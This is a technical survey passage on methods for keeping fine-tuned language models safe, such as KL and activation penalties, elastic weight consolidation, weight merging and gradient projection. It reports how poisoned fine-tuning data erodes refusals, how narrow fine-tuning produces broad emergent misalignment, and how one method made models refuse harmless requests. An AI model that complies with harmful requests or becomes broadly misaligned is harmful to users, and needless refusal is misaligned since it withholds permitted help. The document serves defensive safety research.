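The penalty did not lower the model's score on the Faroese questions, which was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Five repeats of plain fine-tuning averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the improvement is probably real, although the penalized score comes from one run. The answers are passages copied from a given text. A model that already copies well may need to change its predictions much less to learn this task than to learn a new meaning of the plus sign, even though it scored zero on both tasks before fine-tuning.

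Most customers' tasks are probably closer to the Faroese one, but the penalty can also limit learning on an ordinary task. In the reinforcement-learning experiment on grade-school math, accuracy averaged over three seeds was 90.7% without the penalty, 87.7% at a strength of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0. The model scored 66.3% before training, so the strongest penalty prevented any gain.

### Penalties on activations

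A penalty can also apply to the activations inside the network, on the theory that a model with unchanged internal features will keep its old abilities. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed one such method, LDIFS, in 2024. The name refers to distance in feature space, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\, \lVert \mathbf{x}_\theta - \mathbf{x}_{\theta_0} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_\theta$ is the model's activations at every token in the selected layers, concatenated into one vector. Kaczér and colleagues used every fifth layer to save memory and computed the distance on the target data.

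The penalty had almost no effect. At a strength of 1.0, general misalignment was 3.6% for code, 26.8% for legal, 20.2% for medical and 24.4% for security advice, all within two percentage points of the unprotected model's rates. Weaker settings, down to 0.01, gave similar results. In-domain rates and coherence also barely changed, and the model learned the swapped operators about as well as with plain fine-tuning.

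The penalty was probably too weak at every strength tested, because one that held the activations in place should also have slowed learning of the target task. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a much stronger penalty would do. The distance may also measure the wrong thing, because it counts all directions in activation space equally. If broad misalignment depends mainly on a few of them, a model could become misaligned without its activations moving very far.

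A similar penalty did much better at preserving refusals. Li and Hoiem's original Learning without Forgetting runs the new task's inputs through the old network and trains the new network to keep giving the same outputs for them. Alssum and colleagues adapted it to compare the last hidden states, the final activations from which the model computes its next-token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LwF} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{user}}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{user}}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{safe}}(x)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

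Both terms use the customer's data $\mathcal{D}_{user}$, and $h_{\theta_{safe}}$ is the last hidden state of the safety-trained model. With clean data, this method reduced the attack success rate of LLaMA2-7B from 66.0% to 2.7% after training on math, from 46.4% to 4.3% after programming, and from 6.2% to 2.1% after movie reviews. The share of math problems solved fell from 24.8% to 20.4%, and scores on the other tasks fell by less than two points.

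It isn't clear why one activation penalty worked and the other did not. The last hidden state directly determines the output, so penalizing changes to it is close to penalizing changes to the output. The two studies also measured different failures, and eroded refusals may be easier to prevent with an activation penalty than emergent misalignment.

Output penalties seem to preserve some internal structure as well. In one of the models they trained on math, Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This distance was 87% of its original size with a KL penalty of 0.05 and 92% with stronger penalties.

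### The collapse on poisoned data

Learning without Forgetting failed abruptly as the share of harmful examples in the customer's data grew. Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the math data with harmful requests and compliant answers. The attack success rate was 2.7% with 10% poisoned data, 55.6% with 20%, and 59.9% with 30%. Plain fine-tuning had rates of 83.3% at 20% and 84.8% at 30%, so Learning without Forgetting still gave some protection, but not enough to be useful.

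They attribute the collapse to a known problem with distillation, or training one model to imitate another, which tends to fail when the new data differ greatly from the imitated model's training data. Computing the penalty on the target data may also matter. The only harmful requests in that data come with compliant answers, so for each one, one term of the loss favors compliance and the other favors the state that led to a refusal. The method has no separate examples of refusing.

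The result at 10% is somewhat suspicious. For math and movie reviews, the attack success rates and task scores reported for poisoned data are identical to those for clean data, as is the attack success rate for programming. Separately trained models would rarely match this closely, and the other methods' figures differ between clean and poisoned data. If someone copied the clean results by mistake, the protection might already have started to fail at 10%.

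### A KL penalty on preservation data

The selective-generalization experiments moved the KL penalty from the target data $T$ to the preservation data $A$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(T) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\left[D_{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x))\right]$$

In principle this removes the conflict with the target, because the model can change its medical advice as much as it needs to fit the training data, as long as it still answers the preservation prompts as before. Soligo and colleagues used the same idea, penalizing changes in other domains, to train models that gave bad advice only about medicine.

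The researchers compared seven methods on bad medical advice, and this penalty gave the best balance between learning the target and staying aligned elsewhere. It did much better than mixing in the same 300 or so examples, and longer training improved the balance further. It also outperformed a penalty on activations, which averages the squared distance between the two models over all $L$ layers:

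$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(T) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x) - h^{(l)}_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

Two models can give the same answers with different activations, so this version may forbid internal changes that would have done no harm.

The researchers attribute the KL penalty's advantage over mixing to how each method uses the preservation answers. Mixing trains the model to imitate the answers, including their flaws, whereas the penalty uses them only as text on which to compare the model being trained with the reference model. If the reference model gives a token in one of the answers a probability of 0.05, mixing pushes that probability toward 1, while the penalty discourages any change from 0.05. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the penalty has no effect until the target data begin to change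 the model.

This explanation predicts that the gap should shrink if the reference model writes the answers. Suppose rehearsal uses answers $y$ sampled from the reference model's distribution $p_0$. Its expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}[-\log p_\theta(y)] = H(p_0) + D_{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_0)$ doesn't depend on the model in training, so minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out this equivalence and compares the KL penalty with ordinary rehearsal on old tasks. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, but rehearsal was only slightly worse, whether its examples were real or generated by the original model. Both methods used a heavy weight of 10 on the old data.

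So the KL penalty's large advantage in the medical experiment probably came more from poor preservation answers than from KL itself. The penalty may still have a smaller advantage, because it compares the probabilities of every possible token at each position, while a sampled answer contains only one. That should make the penalty less noisy when there are only a few hundred examples.

A provider that distrusts the answers in its preservation data can therefore use them only to compute a KL penalty, instead of having the reference model rewrite them. Neither approach makes up for cases missing from the data.

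### Storing the old outputs

In the version of Dark Experience Replay that Alssum and colleagues tested, the memory $\mathcal{B}$ holds harmful requests, refusals and the logits $z$ that the safety-trained model produced. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DER} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{user}}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert_2^2\right]$$

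Matching logits is somewhat stricter than matching probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but this loss would still penalize it. Storing the logits can also be a burden. LLaMA2 has 32,000 possible tokens, so saving all the logits for 250 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A provider that uses LoRA can avoid this by switching the adapter off and recomputing the logits.

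The method protected refusals well. With clean data, the attack success rate was between 0.5% and 0.7% on all three tasks, and task scores fell by one to three points. With 10% poisoned data, the attack success rate rose to 2.3% for math, 5.9% for movie reviews and 1.7% for programming. The rates for math and programming were less than half those with plain rehearsal of safety data, but the rate for movie reviews was hardly better.

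Dark Experience Replay also kept the attack success rate low under heavier poisoning. At 20% poisoning, its rate was 3.5%, compared with 55.6% for Learning without Forgetting, and at 30% its rate was 4.8%. At 10%, reducing the memory from 250 examples to 50 increased the rate from 2.3% to 3.5%. Results on two other models support the same conclusion. On math with Mistral-7B, Dark Experience Replay had an attack success rate of 7.1% and solved 48.2% of the problems, close to the unprotected model's 49.8%. Learning without Forgetting had a rate of 12.5% and solved 36.6%.

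The drawback is that the model also refused safe requests that merely look dangerous. It refused 14.4% of them after training on math, 8.9% after movie reviews and 16.1% after programming, compared with about 1% after plain fine-tuning and 1.4% to 3.0% with Learning without Forgetting. Alssum and colleagues suspect the cause is the extra safety data, which contained only requests the model should refuse. Adding harmless requests that look dangerous might help, as with plain rehearsal.

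### Whether divergence predicts forgetting

All of these penalties rely on the assumption that a model will behave like its reference model if their outputs are close. For prompts from the old task, this is nearly true by definition. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the old model had learned its task perfectly, forgetting, measured as the rise in cross-entropy, equals the average KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on that task.

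*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a related limit for tasks with a score. If the score lies between 0 and 1, answers have $H$ tokens and the average divergence per token is $D$, the expected score can fall by at most $\sqrt{HD/2}$. For 100-token answers, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the drop to 0.1. At 0.02 per token, the limit is 1, which is the score's full range and so guarantees nothing.

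Both results concern divergence on the old task, which for a chat model is too broad to list. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the bolder claim that divergence on the *new* task is enough to predict forgetting. They first trained a small network to label handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognize pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so they could produce networks that did equally well on the new task but had diverged from the original by different amounts.

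Divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about clothing. The size of the change in activations explained 52% to 55%. The change in weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to require the least divergence, and more otherwise. In language models with 3 billion parameters, divergence explained 71% of the variation in scores on unrelated benchmarks.

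Later work has found a weaker and less regular relation:

- Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks, so divergence explained only about 27% of the variation. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, a run with a divergence of 39 lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while one with a divergence of 48 lost 28.9.
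- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on a biomedical one it often went with less forgetting of instruction-following. Each correlation rests on only six runs.
- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the original claim for safety. After models had trained on grade-school math, their safety and helpfulness scores were lower the further they had moved from the starting model.
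- *CRAFT* (2026) reports a negative correlation of −0.65 over 11 tasks. Its method gives less weight to updates that diverge more, so this is evidence about the method and not much of a counterexample.

A correlation also doesn't show that a penalty would help. Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL term and has a lower rate of forgetting, but when Chen and colleagues removed the term, the balance of learning and forgetting stayed about the same in nearly every case. The model kept its old skills because it learned from answers it had just generated itself. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty, and the model still stayed closer to the original than one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

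Divergence on the target data may be a poor guide to emergent misalignment for a more basic reason. A model that is harmful only about medicine and one that is harmful in general can give much the same answers to medical questions, so their divergence from the reference model on those questions would be about the same. Penalizing that divergence can remove changes that the target doesn't need, as it seems to have done with insecure code. Beyond that, the penalty can reduce general harm only by making the model learn less of the target. To tell the two models apart, a provider has to measure divergence on other prompts.

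## Penalties for changing important weights

A KL penalty has to compare two models on some text at every training step. A weight penalty uses preservation data only once, before the fine-tune, to estimate how much each weight matters to the behavior worth keeping. During training, the penalty is larger for changing weights that matter more. The provider could delete the preservation data once it had the estimates.

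Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the standard method of this kind. In tests so far, it has protected refusals unevenly. There appears to be no published test of it on emergent misalignment.

### From the old task to a penalty

EWC treats learning two tasks in a row as Bayesian updating, as Wang, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025). If the old and new data are independent given the weights $\theta$, then

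$$p(\theta \mid D_{old}, D_{new}) \propto p(D_{new} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D_{old})$$

The negative logarithm of the first factor is the ordinary loss on the new data. The second factor, the old task's posterior, measures how plausible the weights are given the old data alone. If we knew this posterior exactly, we could discard the old data without losing any information about the weights.

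Nobody can write down the posterior for a network with billions of weights, so EWC approximates it near $\theta^*$, the weights at the end of training on the old task. If $\theta^*$ is a peak of the posterior, the slope there is zero and the first term that matters is quadratic:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_{old}) \approx \text{const} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top F\, (\theta - \theta^*)$$

This step, called the Laplace approximation, replaces the posterior with a bell curve centered on $\theta^*$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the weights. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, with one number per weight:

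$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{old}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta = \theta^*}$$

A weight is important if a small change in it would noticeably change the probabilities of the model's answers. The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(D_{new}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

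To protect a chat model, $D_{new}$ is the target data, $D_{old}$ is the preservation data and $\theta^*$ is the reference model.

The Fisher matrix also approximates the KL divergence between models with nearby weights, as *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) notes. EWC is therefore a rough substitute for a KL penalty on preservation data. It takes less compute per step, but it relies on the weights staying close to their starting values and ignores interactions between them.

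The first assumption seems reasonable early in training. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a quadratic estimate of the rise in the old task's loss was most accurate at the start of training on the new task.

Ignoring interactions between weights can cause larger errors. Suppose the old task's loss is $50(a-b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are two weights that start at zero. Moving both to 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged, but if the loss is $50(a+b)^2$ instead, the same move raises it by 50. EWC would estimate an increase of 25 in both cases, because the diagonal is the same, with an importance of 100 for each weight. Wang and colleagues measured this problem in a small image-generating network whose complete Fisher matrix fitted in memory. The relative error of the diagonal version was close to 1, about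 as large as if they had replaced the whole matrix with zeros. The error might be larger or smaller in language models.

### An example with two weights

Two weights $a$ and $b$ start at (0, 0). Their importances to the old task are 100 and 0.1, the loss on the new task is $(a + b - 1)^2$, and $\lambda$ is 1. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss on the new task. Plain gradient descent changes both weights equally and reaches (0.5, 0.5).

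EWC adds a penalty of $50a^2 + 0.05b^2$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$2(a+b-1) + 100a = 0, \qquad 2(a+b-1) + 0.1b = 0$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $a = 0.001b$, and the solution is about (0.001, 0.95). The new task's loss is only 0.002, and the estimated harm to the old task falls from 12.5 to 0.05. If the importance estimates are right, this is an excellent result.

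But the importances measure only how much each weight matters to the behavior in the preservation data. Suppose the model also has a good habit that no preservation example covers, and that the loss on it rises by $5b^2$. The table shows what happens to this habit.

| | Weights (a, b) | New task's loss | Estimated harm to old task | Harm to the uncovered habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
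| EWC | (0.001, 0.95) | 0.002 | 0.05 | 4.5 |

EWC more than triples the harm to the uncovered habit because it shifts the change into a weight that looked unimportant. Rehearsal with too narrow a sample also leaves other behavior unprotected, but it doesn't specifically push the change into the weights which that behavior needs. EWC does, because it penalizes changes to those weights the least.

The weights also move further overall with EWC (0.95 instead of 0.71), so it doesn't necessarily keep a model close to the original in ordinary distance.

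A low Fisher-weighted distance also doesn't reliably indicate a good result. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) compares LoRA methods for learning several text-classification tasks in sequence. Its method changed high-importance weights more than two rival methods did, yet performed better overall. This shows that avoiding changes to important weights isn't always best, but it doesn't show that the model forgot less, because overall performance also depends on how well the model learns new tasks.

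### Estimating importance in a language model

To estimate each weight's importance, a provider runs the preservation examples through the reference model, computes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, squares it and averages over the examples. This step involves no training.

The exact formula for the Fisher information averages over every answer the model might give, which is impossible to compute for a language model. Sampling answers from the model gives an unbiased estimate. The *empirical Fisher* is more common and takes less computation because it uses the answers already in the dataset, as *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) explains. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that the field usually uses an even cruder approximation.

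Choosing between the true and empirical Fisher information can greatly change the scale of the importances. Suppose the model refuses a request with 99% probability, and raising a certain weight by 1 raises the log-odds of refusing by 1. The weight's true Fisher information is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. If the dataset contains only the refusal, the empirical value is 0.01², or 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. A penalty strength that works with one estimate would therefore be far too weak or too strong with the other.

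In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a gap of similar size in practice. On a set of image-classification tasks, the best $\lambda$ was 10⁵ with the exact Fisher, estimated from 500 examples, and 10⁷ with the empirical Fisher. Final accuracy was almost the same, at 88.3% and 87.9%.

Memory is a larger obstacle. Plain EWC stores the current weights, the old weights and an importance value for every weight. For a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, each of these three sets takes 14 gigabytes, on top of the other memory that training needs.

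LoRA keeps the old weights frozen under the adapter, but it is harder to decide what to penalize. If $U$ and $V$ are the adapter's two thin matrices, the change to the layer is their product $UV$. Estimating importances for the entries of $U$ and $V$ separately would give the same change many different penalties. For example, if $U$ and $V$ are single numbers, each with an importance of 1, then $u = 1$ and $v = 0.01$ give a sum of squares of about 1, while $u = v = 0.1$ gives 0.02, even though both change the layer's weight by 0.01. A new adapter also starts with one matrix at zero, which makes the gradient for the other matrix zero, so all of the other matrix's entries would look unimportant.

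Zheng and colleagues therefore penalize the product:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(D_{new}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\, (UV)_{ij}^2$$

On ten image-classification tasks learned in sequence, final accuracy was 83.0% with no penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties on the two matrices and 87.9% with the penalty on their product. But penalizing the product loses some of LoRA's memory savings, because it needs an importance value for every entry of the full weight matrix. In the image experiments, memory use rose from about 18 to 24 gigabytes, while training time hardly changed.

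The method also worked on language models learning five text-classification datasets in sequence. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles to one another.

An alternative from 2017, Synaptic Intelligence, estimates importance during the old task's training instead of afterward. At every step it multiplies each weight's movement by the gradient, which gives the weight's share of the fall in loss. It adds up these shares and divides by the square of the weight's total movement:

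$$\Omega_i = \frac{\sum_t -g_{i,t}\, \Delta\theta_{i,t}}{(\theta_i^{end} - \theta_i^{start})^2 + \xi}$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient at step $t$, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty has the same form as in EWC, with $\Omega_i$ in place of $F_i$. Computing $\Omega_i$ requires no extra pass over the old data, but whoever ran the safety training must have recorded the totals during it. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can't recover them later.

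### Results on refusals

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, first tested EWC on handwritten digits and Atari games, where it let one network learn several tasks in sequence. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title, which confirmed on altered digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. In such experiments, the sample used to estimate each weight's importance covers nearly all the behavior that needs to be preserved.

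Refusals are a harder case. The table shows how EWC did in the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, who fine-tuned a safety-trained LLaMA2-7B on clean data. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the score on the customer's task, both in percent. MagMax is a merging method described below, and Dark Experience Replay, from the previous section, stores old outputs.

| Method | Math | Movie reviews | Programming |
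|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC was too weak when the model was trained on math and too strong when it was trained on programming. After math training, the model still complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, and the penalty had lowered its math score by only one point. After programming training, it complied with far fewer but had lost more than half of its programming score. A different $\lambda$ for each task might give better results, but a provider would have to find it for every customer. Alssum and colleagues left EWC out of their tests on poisoned data because its trade-off on clean data was already poor.

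Bach and colleagues tested EWC on three chat models, which they fine-tuned on four harmless datasets in a row: general instructions, grade-school math, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages and three random seeds, the attack success rate fell with EWC from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 16.6% to 14.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Task performance stayed within about a point of what the models reached without EWC.

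Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama-3.1 less safe, but their figures only partly support this. On the first set of harmful requests, the model complied with 40.2% with EWC, slightly better than the 44.2% without protection. On a second, more varied set, EWC did worse, at 31.0% against 27.8%, but this three-point difference is small compared with the reported spread of 6.7. EWC probably did little for this model. Its results weren't much better when the order of the datasets changed. In one order, the Llama model complied with 15.5% of harmful requests with EWC and 7.8% when Bach and colleagues simply trained it on a random subset of the data.

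EWC still did better than a KL penalty on all three models in the main comparison. The KL penalty left the rate at 33.5% for Qwen2.5 and 43.6% for Llama-3.1, and slightly raised it for Qwen3. So the weak results aren't specific to penalties on weights.

Which behaviors the penalty protects depends largely on the examples used to compute the importances. Bach and colleagues describe EWC as protecting weights that are critical to tasks. Importances computed on math problems would protect refusals only where refusing and solving math problems rely on the same weights.

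A quadratic approximation may also fit firm refusals poorly. In the earlier example, the weight behind a 99% refusal has an importance of 0.0099, while a weight with the same effect on an even choice has an importance of 0.25. Small changes to the first weight are harmless, but moving it far enough to lower the log-odds by 5 cuts the probability of refusing from 99% to 40%. The KL divergence is then about 0.86, while EWC's estimate is only 0.12. Bach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this pattern is typical. In several open models, small random changes to the weights left safety intact, but beyond a certain distance it collapsed abruptly. An estimate based only on small changes would miss that collapse.

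In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) report a better result, with up to 50% less loss of alignment than with ordinary LoRA and no loss of task performance. They use the Fisher matrix to split the LoRA update into an "alignment-critical" part and a task-specific part, and penalize the first according to its importance. They also penalize the task-specific part and add further penalties to keep the two parts separate, so the result is weak evidence about EWC alone. They compute the Fisher matrix from the task loss, which is an odd way to find directions that matter for safety, but they did find that even small updates along its leading directions reduced refusals considerably.

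### Merging weights after training

MagMax repairs the weights after ordinary fine-tuning. It needs the base model before safety training, the safety-trained model and the fine-tuned model. For each weight, it computes the change from the base model to each of the other two and keeps whichever is larger in magnitude. It then multiplies these changes by a scaling factor and adds them to the base model.

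Suppose safety training raised a weight to 0.03 above its base value, and the customer's fine-tune then lowered it to 0.01 above. MagMax restores the 0.03. If the fine-tune had instead moved the weight to 0.05 below its base value, MagMax would keep that change and lose the one from safety training.

The rule assumes that large weight changes are important, which may not be true. But MagMax protected refusals much better than EWC after training on math, and about as well after training on the other two tasks. Its programming score fell less than EWC's but still by almost a third. MagMax requires no further training or preservation data, so it's easy to try, but a provider needs the base model to use it. Rehearsal and Dark Experience Replay did much better, and Alssum and colleagues didn't test MagMax on poisoned data either.

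### Why distance in weights could favor broad misalignment

None of these methods seems to have been tested directly on emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues compared five protections, none of which is a penalty on weights. The closest evidence comes from *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which penalizes a fixed set of the model's internal features during a harmful fine-tune. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. The further training may have brought it back through features outside the set, much as training moved the weight with the smaller penalty in the two-weight example.

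There is also a reason to think that the simplest weight penalty could be counterproductive. It gives every weight the same price:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(D_{new}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$$

Many fine-tunes already include a similar but weaker penalty. Ordinary weight decay pulls a LoRA adapter's matrices toward zero, which pulls the model back toward the reference model.

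Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution, which is to be harmful about everything, fits bad medical advice better than the narrow solution when both changes are the same size. Kaczér and colleagues summarize this as general misalignment needing a smaller update. Suppose the general solution needs a change of length 1 to reach a certain loss, and the narrow solution needs 1.5. The penalties are then 0.5$\lambda$ and 1.125$\lambda$, so the penalty favors the general solution, and raising $\lambda$ widens the gap.

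This is an inference from their measurements, and nobody appears to have tested it. It could be wrong for at least two reasons. A strong penalty would limit both solutions, so it might reduce general misalignment along with the target behavior. The argument also assumes two distinct solutions, but Li and colleagues found that harmfulness fades gradually as prompts get further from the training data. If the solutions form a continuum, the penalty might weaken the misbehavior everywhere.

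EWC might avoid the problem, because it penalizes changes to some weights more than others. If the importances come from good answers to everyday questions, a solution that changes those answers should incur a larger penalty than one that changes only medical advice. With the complete Fisher matrix, the penalty would be close to the KL penalty that Soligo and colleagues used to obtain narrow models. EWC keeps only the matrix's diagonal, and it's unclear how much of the difference between the two solutions' penalties would remain. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on training prompts and on general ones. If the same weights produce both shifts, no set of penalties on individual weights could separate them. Importances computed only on refusals look even less promising, since the insecure-code version of GPT-4o became broadly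 misaligned while it still refused harmful requests.

An experiment could settle much of this. It would fine-tune one model on bad medical advice with no penalty, with the same penalty on changes to every weight (at several strengths), and with EWC using importances from either everyday answers or refusals. It would repeat each setup with several random seeds. Any strong penalty lowers both in-domain and general misalignment, so the experiment should compare models with the same in-domain rate. If the inference is right, general misalignment at a given in-domain rate should rise as the uniform penalty gets stronger, and EWC based on everyday answers should lower it.

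## Projecting out conflicting gradients

Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on preservation data. It uses this data throughout training, whereas EWC uses it only before the fine-tune. The main difference from rehearsal is that gradient projection, in its basic form, never trains the model on the preservation examples.

The method has protected refusals very well when the customer's data were harmless, but less well when the data included harmful examples. There is little evidence about its effect on emergent misalignment.

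### The A-GEM rule

A-GEM (Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory) computes two gradients at every step: $g_T$ on a batch of target data and $g_A$ on a batch of preservation data. If their dot product is zero or positive, a small step on the target doesn't raise the preservation loss, and A-GEM leaves $g_T$ alone. If the dot product is negative, it replaces $g_T$ with

$$g' = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A$$

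Suppose the target gradient $g_T$ is (3, −1) and the preservation gradient $g_A$ is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −5, so a plain step with a small learning rate $\eta$ would raise the preservation loss by about $5\eta$. The squared length of $g_A$ is 5, so the rule adds $g_A$ to $g_T$ once, giving (2, 1). The dot product of (2, 1) with $g_A$ is zero, so a small step using the new gradient barely changes the preservation loss.

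This protection slows learning. The plain step would have lowered the target loss by $10\eta$, and the projected one lowers it by $5\eta$. In general, the share of progress lost is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Here the cosine is −0.71, so half the progress is lost.

Alssum and colleagues write that the rule formally ensures the loss on the stored examples doesn't rise. This is true only to first order, for very small steps taken exactly along the projected gradient.

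Other projection methods differ in when they project and which gradient they correct. Some project at every step, even when the gradients agree. With a target gradient of (3, 2), a plain step would lower the preservation loss by $\eta$, and A-GEM would allow it. Projecting anyway gives (3.2, 1.6), and the step no longer lowers the preservation loss. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a method that projects only when the gradients conflict, but picks at random which of the two to correct, so that it doesn't always favor the same objective.

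The other choice is what to project against. A fresh preservation gradient requires an extra pass through the model at every step. Orthogonal gradient descent avoids this by storing a set $S$ of gradients from the old task and removing the component along each of them:

$$g' = g_T - \sum_{s \in S} \frac{g_T \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s$$

*FOGO* (2026) points out that the set of stored gradients grows with the number of tasks, which makes the method impractical for large models. With LoRA, though, each stored gradient is only as large as the adapter, because it has one number for each trained weight. Stored gradients also go out of date as the weights change. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) adds that methods of this type struggle when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. A chat model's inputs nearly always do, since harmful and harmless requests share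 a format and most of their vocabulary.

### How the optimizer can undo the projection

Language models are usually trained with Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a measure of that gradient's recent size. Each weight therefore has its own effective learning rate. When a projected gradient is passed to Adam, the resulting update points in a different direction from the projected gradient.

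If Adam halves the second coordinate in the example, the step becomes (2, 0.5). Its dot product with (−1, 2) is −1, so the preservation loss rises again, by $\eta$. Without projection, the same rescaling would raise it by $4\eta$. If Adam halves the first coordinate instead, the step is (1, 1) and the preservation loss falls by $\eta$. So Adam's rescaling can raise or lower the preservation loss, depending on past gradients.

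In *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023), a network learning several video games in sequence forgot the earlier ones when Adam received projected gradients. Projecting Adam's updates instead of the gradients solved the problem.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, describe a second problem, which affects methods that remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient in protected directions. The smaller gradient also shrinks the number Adam divides by, which raises the effective learning rate in those directions by a factor of about $1/(1-\alpha)$ and roughly cancels the reduction in the gradient. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the predicted factor is 2, and they measured 2.14 in a 256-million-parameter model.

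They fixed this by computing Adam's divisor from the unprojected gradient. On eight text domains learned in sequence, the forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 with the fix. When the domains overlapped heavily, the ordinary methods helped only a little, scoring 12.5 to 12.8 against 13.2 without protection. Rehearsal with a store of only 0.5% did better, at 11.6. The fix lowered the score to 9.4, but only when the projection strength also adapted to the overlap.

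In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a result that contradicts the advice to project Adam's output. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to label sentiment with arbitrary codes, then checked whether it still correctly answered prompts it had answered correctly before. The table gives the percentage of correct answers it kept, averaged over eight seeds, on a set of 23 prompts and on two stricter sets of 60.

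| Training | 23 prompts | Stricter sets |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Projection after Adam | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Projection before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 |
| 10% rehearsal | 97.8 | 74.0 |

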